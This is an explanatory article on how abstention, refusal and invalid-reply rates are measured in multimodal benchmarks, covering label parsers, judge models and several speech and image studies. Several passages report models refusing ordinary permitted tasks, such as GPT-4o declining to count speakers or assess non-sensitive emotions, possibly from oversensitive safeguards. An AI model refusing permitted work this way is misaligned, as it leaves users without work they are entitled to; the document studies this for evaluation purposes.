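# Measuring whether multimodal models follow instructions through abstention and refusal rates

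## What abstention and refusal rates are meant to measure

A multimodal model is a language model that takes images, video or audio as well as text and replies in text. Researchers often test such a model as they would a classifier. They give it a photograph, clip or recording, tell it to pick one answer from a list, and count how often it picks correctly. But the model can write anything, and some of its replies contain none of the listed answers. Abstention and refusal rates measure how often this happens. Some researchers use these rates to measure how well a model follows instructions, while others use them to measure whether it declines to answer when it has no good answer. Researchers also often use the same term for different quantities.

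Recent models still produce replies that a scoring program cannot read. *WorldPhy* (2026) is a robotics benchmark in which general vision-language models judge physical plausibility along seven dimensions. Claude Opus 5.5 gave a readable reply in 74.67% of 600 attempts. The rate was 100% for Qwen3.6-27B and 12.83% for the later Qwen3.8-27B.

### One recording and six replies

Suppose a model is given a recording of a speaker who sounds sad, with the instruction to answer with one of "angry, happy, sad, neutral". This is a closed-set prompt, meaning that it lists the permitted answers and requires the model to give one of them. The four words are its label set. With an open-ended prompt, the model could describe how the speaker feels in any wording. Here are six replies a model might give to the closed-set prompt.

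| Reply | Did the model hear the emotion? | Did it follow the instruction? |
|---|---|---|
| "sad" | Probably, though a blind guess is right one time in four | Yes |
| "happy" | Probably not | Yes |
| "melancholy" | Probably | No |
| "I cannot process audio" | Unknown | No |
| A remark about the weather | Unknown | No |
| An empty string | Unknown | No |

A plain accuracy score doesn't distinguish between failing to hear the emotion and failing to follow the instruction. It gives zero both to "happy", which is in the permitted form but wrong, and to "melancholy", which is roughly right but not in a permitted form.

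*VocalAffectBench* (Debaupte, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) is a real benchmark that comes close to this item. It plays 280 clips of acted speech to audio systems and asks for one of seven emotions. The prompt requires the listed words verbatim and forbids synonyms, but the scoring script converts synonyms to the listed words before marking, so a model that uses them loses no marks. This is sensible if the aim is to find out which emotions a model can recognize, but it discards the evidence on whether the model followed the instruction.

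On the same benchmark, six systems answered "neutral" in 45.3% of cases, although only one clip in seven was neutral. Debaupte and colleagues point out that a "neutral" answer may reflect uncertainty as well as a failure to notice any feeling. If so, some of these answers were abstentions given as valid labels, and counting missing labels would not detect them.

### Invalid replies, abstentions and refusals

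A reply to a closed-set prompt is invalid if a reader cannot extract exactly one permitted label from it. The last four rows of the table are all invalid, and so is "sad or angry", which gives two labels. The parser is the program that extracts the label. "Melancholy" is also an out-of-set answer, which is a substantive answer outside the label set. An out-of-set answer need not be correct, so "bored" would also count.

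An abstention is a reply that declines to give the requested answer, for any reason. A refusal is an abstention on grounds of policy or safety, whether it comes from the model or from a filter around it. "I cannot process audio" is an abstention but not a refusal, because the reason given is inability. "For privacy reasons I don't judge people's feelings from their voices" would be a refusal. An empty string is harder to classify because a filter may have blocked the reply or the software may have crashed, and the output looks the same in both cases. It is safest to count it as invalid.

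An abstention can be a valid reply. If the prompt adds "unknown" to the four emotions as an abstention option, a model that chooses it both abstains and follows the instruction. But the sad speaker is clearly audible, so "unknown" would be a false abstention here, meaning that the model could have answered the question from the input.

Refusals in the strict sense do occur in speech tests, because some developers train for them. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI trained that model to refuse to identify a person by voice, and to refuse guesses with no basis in the recording, such as how intelligent a speaker is. The effect on a benchmark can be drastic. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SEA-SpeechBench*, asked models whether two clips came from the same speaker. GPT-4o scored 14.49 out of 100, which looks like a model that cannot tell voices apart. In fact it had refused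 89.5% of the queries and was right on every one it answered. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored almost the same, 15.55, and also refused often, but it made real mistakes when it did answer. Two nearly equal scores therefore had rather different causes. (GPT-4o's perfect record does not prove it could have handled the other 89.5%, since it may have answered only the easy pairs.)

Evaluators usually have to guess why a model refused. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode* that GPT-4o also declined to count the speakers in a recording, a task that raises no obvious safety concern. They suspect that training against false statements makes the model decline tasks it does badly, but they could not distinguish this from the effect of an oversensitive safeguard.

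A published "refusal rate" can mix such causes. In *EmoNet-Voice*, Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2025) report the share of speech samples for which a system declined to assess an emotion: 0.00% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 27.59% for GPT-4o Audio Preview and 39.16% for Hume Voice, a specialised emotion service. They attribute the high figures to safety constraints around topics such as intoxication. That may explain part of the figures, but Hume also accepted clips of at most five seconds, while the benchmark's clips average ten, and it did not cover all forty emotions. GPT-4o Audio Preview has a score for sexual lust but none for surprise, gratitude or hope, which are not sensitive topics.

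### A tally of 100 recordings

Now suppose a researcher runs the four-emotion prompt on 100 clear recordings, with no abstention option. The numbers are invented.

| Kind of reply | Count |
|---|---|
| Correct label | 60 |
| Wrong label | 15 |
| Out-of-set answer | 10 |
| Abstention | 8 |
| Irrelevant reply | 4 |
| Empty reply | 3 |

The first model's strict accuracy, which counts every invalid reply as wrong, is 60%. A second model that gave 60 correct labels and 40 wrong ones would have the same accuracy, even though it followed the prompt every time. The rate of invalid replies distinguishes the two models, since it is 25% for the first (10 + 8 + 4 + 3) and zero for the second. Excluding invalid replies also gives a higher estimate of how well the first model recognizes audio. It was right on 60 of the 75 recordings for which it gave a usable label, so its accuracy on valid replies is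 80%.

This model's abstention rate depends on the definition used. *LLaSO* (Sun, Geng and colleagues, 2025), whose speech benchmark reports the rate for closed-set tasks, counts any reply without a valid label as an abstention, which gives a rate of 25%. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention in language models, defines abstention as refusal to answer a query, for whatever reason, which gives a rate of 8%. It expressly excludes replies that ignore or reframe the question, which it classes as failures to follow instructions. The speech benchmark counts some of these same replies as abstentions and uses the rate to measure instruction following.

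Other papers use the term for experiments that the tally cannot reproduce. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, gave language models text-only multiple-choice questions in mathematics, deleted the correct option, and allowed the reply "ABSTAIN". Their abstention rate is the share of usable replies in which the model abstains, and higher is better. Gemini-3.0-Flash scored 90.1% and GPT-4.1-nano scored 47.8%. The calculation excludes badly formed replies, so Qwen3-8B scored a high 89.0% even though, on average, only 76.9% of its replies were eligible to be counted.

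*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), another text-only benchmark, also reports an abstention rate for questions whose correct answer *is* among the options. Every abstention on these questions misses an available correct answer. The rate runs from 0.0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63.0% for ChatGPT Astra. That 63.0% is mostly a failure, while the 90.1% in the mathematics test is mostly a success, even though the two figures seem to describe similar behaviour.

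### Why the count needs a list

The 25% invalid-reply rate is easy to compute because a parser only has to check whether each reply contains exactly one of the four words in the label set. This check doesn't require judging the speaker's mood or having the correct answer, so a researcher could measure the invalid-reply rate on unlabelled recordings, whereas measuring accuracy requires labels.

When the question "How does the speaker feel?" comes without a list of allowed answers, "melancholy" and "like someone who has had bad news" are both good answers, and no reply can be counted as outside the list. "I cannot process audio" is still an abstention, but detecting abstentions now means recognising every way a model might decline. Deciding that a remark about the weather is irrelevant takes a reader who understands both the question and the reply. That reader can be a person or a judge model,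 which is a language model that classifies or grades another model's replies, but either one has to use judgement where the parser applied a rule. Sun and colleagues give this as their reason for reporting no abstention rate on open-ended tasks.

Even with a list of options, the rule can be too strict. A parser that requires an exact match will reject "The speaker is sad" when the listed option is "sad". In *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models*, Verma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on chart reading. They accepted a multiple-choice reply only if, after some processing, it matched an option exactly, and they required a single number for numerical questions. The share of valid replies ranged from 32% to 83%. They could not determine whether the invalid replies showed a limit of the models or of their own protocol, and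 they carried out the later analyses both ways.

Their results also give reason not to treat valid replies as a sign of general ability. The 83% came from MatCha, a small chart-reading model with 0.3 billion parameters. GPT-4V was the most accurate model on all six tests when invalid replies counted as wrong.

### Disobedience or proper caution

If the parser works correctly and the rate is still high, one interpretation is that the model failed to follow the instruction to choose from the list. Sun and colleagues take this view and treat a lower abstention rate as stronger instruction following. That seems fair for the 100 clear recordings, since each had a right answer on the list.

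But suppose the sad speaker is replaced with ten seconds of silence and the prompt stays the same. "Sad" would still follow the instruction exactly, but it would be worthless. The best reply available would be "I can't hear anyone speaking", even though it breaks the instruction. On this second reading, abstention is proper caution, and the worry is that models abstain too little. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste, 2026) tests for this by making about half of 2,079 questions on images and documents unanswerable, for instance by masking the part of a picture that held the answer. On the subset drawn from science and engineering exam questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained on 0.5% of items and GPT-5 on 3.0% when given a plain prompt.

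When a second copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked each answer and could overrule it, the system abstained on 82.9% of the unanswerable questions, up from 1.2%, but its accuracy on the answerable ones fell from 60.7% to 38.2%. An overall abstention rate counts good and bad abstentions together, so readers cannot use it to judge whether the added caution was worth the lost accuracy.

A reply can follow the required format and still be scored as incorrect because it abstains. *JMed48k* (2026) consists of questions from Japanese medical licensing exams, and one of its experiments removes the image a question depends on. GPT-5 family models sometimes replied in exactly the required format, but left the answer field empty and noted in Japanese that the figure was missing. The benchmark scores such replies as incorrect, along with garbled and missing output, so that no model can improve its apparent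 accuracy by skipping hard questions. That rule is reasonable for an exam, but a zero for an abstention like this is not evidence that the model failed to follow instructions.

A high rate of withheld answers on unanswerable questions also doesn't establish that the model noticed what was missing. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) use "refusal" for every reply that withholds an answer and sort these replies by the reason given: insufficient visual evidence, safety, or no particular reason. They also varied the prompt while keeping the images and questions fixed. One added sentence told the model to refuse, with a brief explanation, if the request "should not be answered", but did not mention images or evidence. Across three models and two positions in the prompt, that sentence raised the share of withheld answers by between 18.4 and 41.4 percentage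 points. Some of what looks like caution is therefore a response to being told to refuse, and in that setting a high rate suggests that the model is following its instructions.

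## Counting abstentions against a fixed label list in a speech benchmark

Sun and colleagues released LLaSO-Eval in August 2025 to test how well speech models follow instructions, with abstention rate as one measure. They also released training data and LLaSO-Base, a model they trained on that data and compared with ten others. Their results give several reasons to doubt that a low abstention rate shows good instruction following.

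### The tasks and the prompts

The benchmark has 15,044 samples covering 20 tasks. One is transcription, another is question answering, and the other 18 mostly concern things a transcript would leave out, such as the speaker's age, accent or emotion, whether a voice is synthetic, or which instrument is playing.

The model may read the instruction and hear the material, hear the instruction and read the material, or hear both.

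Eleven of the 20 tasks have closed-set prompts. A typical one lists eleven instruments, from bass to vocal, and ends with "Output only the label." The prompts are open-ended for transcription, question answering, and tasks such as working out what a speaker wants. Age recognition has both kinds, because Sun and colleagues wrote its prompts at three levels of detail.

| Version of the age task | Permitted answers | How the benchmark treats it |
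|---|---|---|
| Ten-year bands | Nine words, from "teens" to "nineties" | Closed-set |
| Five-year bands | 15-19, 20-24, 25-29 or 30+ | Closed-set |
| Exact age | A whole number from 18 to 80 | Open-ended |

The two versions with bands require an exact match with the correct label. For exact age, the score is the average number of years by which the model is off. (The ten-year version has a small trap. Its prompts offer the label "fourties", while the benchmark's list of categories has "forties", so a model that copies the prompt faithfully could fail an exact match.)

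### What counts as an abstention

Sun and colleagues count three kinds of reply as abstentions: refusals, off-topic replies, and any reply that "fails to select a valid label from the predefined set". The third kind includes the other two, so their abstention rate is the share of replies that don't select a valid label.

The definition also doesn't settle how to classify some replies. A reply with two candidate labels is wrong when measuring accuracy, but it could count as either an abstention or a failed attempt to choose. The same problem arises when a model gives the right label and then adds more words. Qwen2.5-Omni routinely added phrases such as "feel free to ask me more", although some of the prompts require the answer alone.

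They report no rate on open-ended tasks because they have no rule for free-form replies. That reason holds for question answering, but it is less convincing for exact age or for pitch, where the model must name a musical note by a number from 0 to 127. The scoring program already searches each of these replies for a number and drops those without one, so it could easily count the dropped replies.

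Leaving out the number of abstentions can make a model look better than it is. Qwen2-Audio returned an empty string for 41 of the 112 pitch recordings and a single full stop for another 30. Its average error of 19.02, the third best among the eleven models, is therefore based on at most 41 replies.

Sun and colleagues mark extreme cases on open-ended tasks by hand. They print "Reject" instead of a score if, in at least 95% of its replies, the model said it could not do the task, described itself as a text-only model, or asked the user to describe the recording. Llama-Omni received this mark on both the exact age and pitch tasks. A model that answered every pitch question with small talk would not be marked "Reject", although the same small talk would count as abstention on a closed-set task.

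### Abstention beside accuracy

The paper shows the abstention rates as colours in a grid of results and as points on charts, but doesn't give the numbers. It does give the accuracies and some counts from a manual check of the replies, which are enough to work out roughly what happened in several cases.

All the closed-set results come from tests that paired a written instruction with a recording. Sun and colleagues also released versions of these tasks with spoken instructions but did not run them, so the results don't show whether models abstain more when they hear the list of labels instead of reading it.

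The benchmark includes question answering in all three arrangements, but a judge model scores each reply from 1 to 5, so refusals aren't counted separately. Salmonn averaged 2.60 with a written instruction and a recording, and 1.50 with audio alone. With audio alone, it often refused, asked for clarification or claimed that the recording had no content. The scores don't show how much of the drop came from these replies, and the questions also differed between the two arrangements.

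The next table gives accuracies for seven of the models on four closed-set tasks. Velocity means how hard a musician struck a note.

| Model | Speaker gender (four datasets) | Age band (two datasets) | Emotion (two datasets) | Velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaSO-Base | 0.76 to 0.99 | 0.70, 0.50 | 0.17, 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Kimi-Audio | 0.66 to 0.98 | 0.17, 0.12 | 0.52, 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 0.67 to 1.00 | 0.23, 0.52 | 0.24, 0.30 | 0.02 |
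| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.35 to 0.53 | 0.11, 0.08 | 0.29, 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Llama-Omni | 0.03 to 0.36 | 0.16, 0.17 | 0.16, 0.04 | 0.07 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 0.04 to 0.12 | 0.02, 0.01 | 0.14, 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Mini-Omni | 0.00 to 0.14 | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.04, 0.07 | 0.00 |

Gender is the easiest column to interpret because a model that picks one of the two labels at random will be right about half the time. GLM-4-Voice was right at most 12% of the time. If a share *v* of its replies gave a valid label and at least half of those were correct, its strict accuracy would be at least *v*/2. With an accuracy of 0.12, *v* is at most 0.24, so at least 76% of its replies were invalid even on its best dataset. Mini-Omni scored zero on three of the four datasets, so under the same assumption nearly all its replies there must have been invalid. The high rate of invalid replies explains these low scores, which don't show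 whether the models can tell a man's voice from a woman's.

Qwen2-Audio scored 0.02 on velocity. It answered 82 of the 100 recordings with a single full stop and got two of the other 18 right, which is 11% if all 18 replies were valid labels. No model scored above 0.22 on this task, so Qwen2-Audio would probably have done badly even if it had always given a label.

The same model scored at least 0.95 on three of the four gender datasets, where the prompts also required one label from a list, so it could evidently follow that kind of instruction. Something specific to velocity seems to have produced the full stops, but the replies don't show what it was.

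A model that rarely abstains can still be inaccurate. Sun and colleagues report that Kimi-Audio rarely abstained on the 18 tasks beyond transcription and question answering, but it scored only 0.17 and 0.12 on the two age-band datasets. Random guessing would be right 11% of the time with nine bands and 25% with four, so Kimi-Audio did worse than guessing on at least one of them. LLaSO-Base also rarely abstained, and it scored below Qwen2-Audio on both emotion datasets.

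### Familiar tasks

LLaSO-Base had an advantage that the other ten models lacked. Sun and colleagues trained it on 13.5 million examples of the benchmark's 20 tasks, with 20 handwritten instructions per task, and drew the benchmark from the same collection. They kept the test samples out of training, but the training data still included many requests to choose from the same lists, with the bare label as the correct reply. For the closed-set tasks, they trained it only in the arrangement used in the test. Familiarity with the format alone could therefore explain why it nearly always gave a valid label.

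Sun and colleagues' broader finding is open to the same doubt. Across the eleven models, those with more training tasks tended to abstain less, and they recommend training on as many kinds of task as possible. This may well be good advice, but the comparison cannot show whether the models learned to follow instructions in general or learned those particular tasks. Where developers had not published their training data, Sun and colleagues instead counted the tasks on which the developers had evaluated the model. The models also differ in purpose and size. Mini-Omni is a conversational system with 0.5 billion parameters, while Kimi-Audio has 7 billion.

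Most models abstained less on tasks about the content of a recording than on tasks about the speaker, which suggests that the rate does not measure a general ability to choose from a list. The manual check also found models that performed a familiar task instead of the one in the prompt. When prompted to extract the entities mentioned in a recording, a task absent from its training, Typhoon-Audio answered, "The speaker is female."

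A better test of LLaSO-Base would use a new task with a new list of labels, or a familiar task with unfamiliar label names. A model that follows instructions should still choose from the list, but one that repeats labels from training might give the old ones.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a text-only study, shows why it helps to vary the instruction itself. It tested whether models abstain according to a threshold stated in the prompt. Adding one line to the prompt raised the abstention rate, which alone would have made the line look effective, but the models' abstentions still did not follow the threshold.

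### Models that always give the same answer

A model that ignores the audio and replies "neutral" to every recording never abstains by the LLaSO definition. It may also have respectable accuracy if that label is common. The first question in *UA-Bench* (2026), a test of underwater sound recognition, is whether a source is "Active" or "Passive". Eight of the 13 equally common types of sound are active, so a program that always answers "Active" scores 61.54%.

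One remedy is to report a score that penalises constant answers. Liu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Hearing*, report the share of valid replies alongside macro-F1. A label's F1 score combines how often the model is right when it gives that label with the share of the true cases it finds. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of these scores across all labels. On a balanced test with four emotions, always answering "neutral" gives an accuracy of 25% but a macro-F1 of only 10%, because the F1 score is 40% for "neutral" and zero for the other three emotions.

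Liu and colleagues tested seven audio models on signals mostly unlike ordinary speech and music, such as radar pulses and earthquake recordings. One task was to sort heart sounds into five categories. Audio Flamingo 3, Doubao 2.0 Mini and Doubao 2.0 Lite gave a valid label every time, and all three had a macro-F1 of exactly 7.74%, compared with 19.79% for random guessing. Most likely, all three gave the same category for every recording.

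Another task converted the changing brightness of stars into very short audio signals. No other model gave a valid label for more than 7.13% of the signals, while Audio Flamingo 3 gave one every time. But its macro-F1 was 0.22%, compared with 8.94% for random guessing. Its labels carried almost no information about the stars, even though it would look like the best model at following the prompt if judged by its abstention rate.

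Yes-or-no questions can have the same problem. In *HalluAudio*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that Kimi-Audio almost never refused questions about speech, and they suggest that such low refusal rates reflect answers better grounded in the audio. But on two sets of questions about whether a transcript matched a recording, Kimi-Audio was right only 15.18% and 13.47% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Zhao and colleagues also list it among the models that answer "yes" too often, which seems a better explanation for its low refusal rate.

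### Models that cannot use the recording

LLaSO-Eval counts a model as abstaining whether it ignores the label list or cannot process the recording. Llama-Omni supports spoken instructions with spoken input, but it received written instructions in the closed-set tasks. Sun and colleagues attribute its many refusals to the narrow range of tasks in its training, though the unfamiliar instruction format may also have contributed.

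GLM-4-Voice and the two Mini-Omni models had a different problem. They received the audio but misinterpreted the task, sometimes replying to the speaker as if in a conversation. Even when the task was transcription, about 43% of Mini-Omni's replies began with phrases like "It sounds like...".

Liu and colleagues make such cases easier to distinguish by sorting invalid replies into four types.

| Type of failure | Example |
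|---|---|
| Unrecognised input | Gemini 3 Flash replied that a radio signal was missing and requested it |
| Input too short | Doubao's software interface rejected a clip of 4 milliseconds because the minimum was 50 |
| Empty reply | Qwen2.5-Omni-3B returned nothing for a heart recording |
| Label or format error | Audio Flamingo 3 answered "Tank" when the label was "Tanker" |

The clip the interface rejected is no evidence about instruction following, because the model never had a chance to answer. On the star signals, only 0.39% of Doubao 2.0 Mini's replies were valid. "Tank" does depart from the list, but only slightly. Audio Flamingo 3's replies were all valid on twelve of the thirteen tasks and all invalid on the ship task that produced "Tank". A single figure for the whole benchmark would make this complete failure on one task look like an occasional lapse.

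Zhao and colleagues keep refusals separate from other wrong answers, which helps to explain some very low scores. They asked Qwen2-Audio whether the speaker had said the first or the second instance of a word faster. It was right 3.35% of the time, and they report that it refused extremely often, so its low score is mostly a result of not answering.

### Results from newer audio models

Recent models may fail to give a valid reply so rarely on ordinary recordings that the failure rate hardly separates them. *MuLA-Bench* (2026) has 5,038 questions about long recordings in several languages. Eight of the ten models gave a valid reply at least 99.84% of the time, and Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash had the lowest rate, at 94.46%. *MuLA-Bench* calls this rate "coverage" and treats it as a check on how the test ran, but its accuracy score still counts every missing reply as wrong.

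Models still differ widely when the task is unusual or the scoring is strict. In *VocalGrad* (2026), a test of how well models perceive changes in sound, 16.1% of Gemini 3 Flash's replies did not exactly match a permitted label, compared with 0.1% for Kimi-Audio. On questions about roughness, the share for Gemini rose to 67.1%. Some of these replies expressed uncertainty or broke off, but others were full sentences that clearly named one of the options. The same model's measured abstention rate can therefore vary greatly with how strict the parser is.

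A benchmark can also measure recognition without reading a written reply. *Right Answers, Inconsistent Evidence* (2026) uses questions with two lettered answers and compares the model's internal scores for "A" and "B". This gives an answer for every recording, even when the model would have written a refusal. The method keeps formatting errors out of the accuracy score, but it cannot show whether the model would have followed the instruction to reply with a letter.

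## Matching a free-form reply to a list of permitted labels

An invalid-reply rate depends on the matching method as well as the model, as the *VocalGrad* results for Gemini 3 Flash showed. Evaluators mostly use one of six methods: exact match, text inclusion, pattern rules, a judge model that extracts the choice, the nearest label in meaning, and constrained decoding, which lets the model write only a listed label. The table shows how the first five would probably handle some invented replies to the prompt that permits "angry", "happy", "sad" and "neutral". The pattern rule here accepts a listed word on its own or after "is".

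| Reply | Exact match | Text inclusion | Pattern rule | Judge model | Nearest label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sad" | sad | sad | sad | sad | sad |
| "The speaker is sad" | invalid | sad | sad | sad | sad |
| "Unhappy" | invalid | happy | invalid | probably sad | sad or happy |
| "Melancholy" | invalid | invalid | invalid | probably sad | probably sad |
| "I cannot tell" | invalid | invalid | invalid | invalid, if its prompt allows that | one of the four |

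### Exact match with a thousand labels

Exact match usually converts the reply and the labels to lower case, then accepts the reply only if it is identical to a label. It takes almost no computation and gives the same result every time. It also gives the highest invalid-reply rate, because a single extra word makes a reply invalid.

Kisel, Volkov and colleagues applied exact match to an unusually long list in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026). They put all 1,000 class names from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, into the prompt and told the models to return only names from the list. Because many of ImageNet's original labels are wrong, annotators first relabelled the 31,250 test images. They found none of the 1,000 classes in 1,345 of the images.

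| Model | Out-of-set answers, all images | Out-of-set answers, images with no listed class |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | 0.9% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4o | 5.3% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | 10.5% | 24.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 26.8% | 42.5% |

Newer models have superseded all four, so these rates are weak evidence about current systems, but the pattern is still informative. When an image contains no listed class, no reply can both follow the instruction and be true. Every model answered outside the list more often on such images, though GPT-4o still named a listed class on 83.6% of them.

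An answer outside the permitted list can be correct, although researchers often call such answers hallucinations. Annotators replaced one photograph's original label, "breakwater", with "albatross" and "mountain". GPT-4o answered "seagull", which is not an ImageNet class. Kisel and colleagues use this photograph to show how a fixed list forces a label onto an object that has no matching class. If the bird is a gull, GPT-4o named it more accurately than the annotators could, but exact match still scores the answer as zero.

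They also sorted the out-of-set answers by type. Depending on the model, 22% to 36% consisted of words from a listed name, such as "keyboard" for "computer keyboard". Up to 3.2% matched names from another widely used version of the ImageNet list, which the models may have learned in training. Very few were abstentions. GPT-4o wrote something like "I don't know" in 6.4% of its out-of-set answers, or for about 105 of the 31,250 images, and LLaVA-OneVision did so for about three. The definition in LLaSO's benchmark would still give LLaVA-OneVision an abstention rate of 26.8%. The "Wrong" category holds all remaining answers, so it can include true ones such as "seagull".

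Some of the difference between models comes from how many images the researchers sent per request. Qwen3-VL and GPT-4o received ten, while the other two received one. In a trial on 625 images, Qwen3-VL gave 28 out-of-set answers with one image per request and 61 with ten. LLaVA-OneVision gave 168 with one and 258 with ten. The instruction to stay on the list was the same throughout.

Kisel and colleagues also tried numbering the classes and asking for a number instead of a name. InternVL3.5 gave six out-of-set answers in each format, while the other three models gave none when answering with numbers. Accuracy fell for all four models. Numbering eliminated LLaVA-OneVision's out-of-set answers, but its accuracy, measured against the original labels, dropped from 42.56% to 7.68%.

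### Text inclusion

Text inclusion scores a reply 1 if the correct label appears anywhere in it and 0 otherwise. *On Large Multimodal Models as Open-World Image Classifiers* (Conti, Mancini and colleagues, 2025) uses it as one of four ways to score answers to open-ended prompts.

Searching a reply only for the correct label can wrongly reject "labrador" when the label is "labrador dog" and wrongly accept "trash can" when the label is "can". It also can't measure the rate of invalid replies, because a score of 0 could mean that the reply contained a different label or no label. A model could score 1 every time by listing all the labels. To count invalid replies, the parser has to search for every label and reject any reply that contains more than one.

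### Pattern rules

Pattern rules search for a label where models usually put it, such as after "Answer:". They take little compute, but someone has to write them, and a careless rule can misclassify a reply. A rule that treats any capital A as option A would record that option for the reply "A definite answer is impossible."

The parser in *StemBind* (2026), a test of abstract visual reasoning, first looks for a single letter between two answer tags. If the tags are missing, it accepts a unique final answer and records the reply as valid after a fallback. It treats a reply with several letters or no final answer as invalid and scores it as wrong.

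Kim and Jung compared parsers of different strictness on their text-only questions. Their strict parser accepts only the requested form, such as "Answer: A", and they recommend it for measuring how well models follow the format. They used a looser parser for their main results because the strict one can reject a clear answer over a small difference in wording.

A single rule can change the invalid-reply rate considerably. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026), a text-only study, applied pattern rules to 345,600 multiple-choice replies. The first rules found an option in 94.1% of them. Another rule, which accepts a letter alone on the first line, found one in a further 4.3% and left 1.5% invalid. Without that rule, the rate would have been 5.9%, nearly four times as high. The study used rules for multiple-choice questions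 because a human check had shown that its judge model credited too many replies.

Rules that suit one model or test may also fail on another. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports how often pattern rules found no answer in replies to text-only tests. On the ARC Challenge science questions, they found no answer in 97.6% of replies from EuroLLM 1.7B, but in 0.0% of those from EuroLLM 9B. For Apertus 70B, the failure rate was 0.1% on ARC Challenge and 21.2% on GPQA, a harder set of science questions. These differences are too large for an average over tests to describe a model well.

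Rules can often match most of a multimodal model's replies to a permitted label. In *VMMU*, Dang, Vo and colleagues (2025) gave models 2,548 Vietnamese exam questions, each as a single image containing the question, the options and any diagrams. The extraction rate, the share of replies in which their rules found a valid option, averaged 99.33% for five proprietary models and 95.07% for ten open-weight ones. Llama-4-Maverick had the lowest rate, at 77.14%, and every other model was above 93%.

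Dang and colleagues conclude that formatting is not a meaningful source of the remaining errors, which seems right for most of the models but not for Llama-4-Maverick. They cite the Llama models as a case where greater size did not help, because Maverick scored 38.37% and the smaller Llama-4-Scout scored 49.06%. But the rules found no option in 22.86% of Maverick's replies. If roughly half of those replies had contained the right choice in a form the rules missed, Maverick would have matched Scout.

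A perfect extraction rate can also be uninformative. Aya-Vision-8B gave a valid option every time, but its accuracy was 25.56%, about the same as random guessing. When Dang and colleagues asked it to transcribe the text in a sample of the images, its output was little like the original. It may well have been choosing options for questions it could not read.

### A judge model that extracts the choice

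When their rules cannot match a reply to an option, some evaluators send it to a judge model. The judge reads the whole reply and returns the option that the evaluated model seems to have chosen. It can recognise a choice expressed in an unexpected way, but it requires an extra model call and makes mistakes.

*LEMON* (2026), a benchmark on instructional videos, first tries pattern rules and then asks GPT-4o to infer the most probable of the permitted options. *Promptception* (2025), which tests how sensitive multimodal models are to the wording of prompts, does the same with GPT-4o mini. Both count a reply as incorrect if neither stage finds an option. *Promptception* uses the second stage partly to recover answers from models that did not follow the instructions precisely.

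A judge model can determine a large part of the result. In *MEENA (PersianMMMU)* (2025), a benchmark of Persian exam questions, pattern rules found no match in about half of the replies. GPT-4o mini, acting as the judge, then inferred the chosen option and separately flagged replies that reported a missing image. Keeping that flag prevents such replies from being counted as ordinary wrong answers, but only if the judge detects the abstention.

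A judge model can give higher or lower scores than pattern rules. In *Seeing Is Believing?*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) used both pattern rules and GPT-4.1-mini to score replies to 1,004 questions about visual illusions and anomalies. For many models the two scores were nearly identical. But on motion illusions, Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.87% with the rules and 99.36% with the judge. The judge's score was the lower one for InternVL3.5-8B on colour illusions when the model reasoned before answering, at 20.70% compared with 33.13% from the rules.

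A rule that missed clearly stated answers could explain the Gemini result. For InternVL, the rules may have picked up an option mentioned in the reasoning instead of the final answer, or the judge may have misread correct replies. The scores alone are not enough to test these explanations, so someone would have to read a sample of the replies on which the two methods disagree.

### The nearest label

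Nearest-label mapping assigns every reply to the listed label closest to it in meaning. A text encoder converts the reply *r* and each label *c* into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings. The program then chooses

label(*r*) = the *c* with the largest cos(*g*(*r*), *g*(*c*)),

where *g* is the encoder and the cosine is larger when two embeddings point in more similar directions. "Melancholy" might have a similarity of 0.7 to "sad" and less to the other three emotions. "I cannot tell" might score 0.21 for "neutral" and slightly less for the rest, and it would still become "neutral". (These numbers are invented.) Unless the program also requires a minimum similarity, the invalid-reply rate after mapping is always zero.

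Kisel and colleagues used this method on the out-of-set answers from their 1,000-class prompt. They also tried an open-ended prompt for a specific description of the main object and mapped every answer to its nearest ImageNet class. The table shows accuracy on the 18,071 images for which the annotators found exactly one correct class.

| Model | List, exact match | List, nearest label | No list, nearest label |
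|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 49.59% | 59.54% | 67.11% |
| Qwen3-VL | 70.15% | 72.90% | 73.61% |
| InternVL3.5 | 67.51% | 67.69% | 62.44% |
| GPT-4o | 80.32% | 81.11% | 76.59% |

Mapping helped LLaVA-OneVision most, partly because it had the most out-of-set answers to map. LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen3-VL did better when the prompt did not include a list of labels, while InternVL3.5 and GPT-4o did better when it did. An evaluation that used only one of these prompts would therefore favour some models over others.

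Most of the mapped answers were still wrong. On these single-class images, the nearest label was correct for 41% of LLaVA-OneVision's out-of-set answers, 30% of Qwen3-VL's, 23% of InternVL3.5's and 20% of GPT-4o's. The study's overall figures are higher because they count every reply as correct when an image contains no listed class. Some of the wrong answers must have been recognition errors, but others may have been reasonable descriptions that the encoder placed nearest to the wrong class.

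The mapping is quick to compute, but its results depend on the encoder and on whether templates are used. Kisel and colleagues tried three encoders, each with and without templates, which are stock phrases containing the class name whose embeddings are averaged. For the same Qwen3-VL replies to a prompt without a list, measured accuracy on the single-class images ranged from 62.45% to 73.61%. With Sentence-BERT, an older encoder, it was at most 65.41%, below the 70.15% that the model achieved with a list and exact matching. The choice of encoder can therefore change which prompt appears better.

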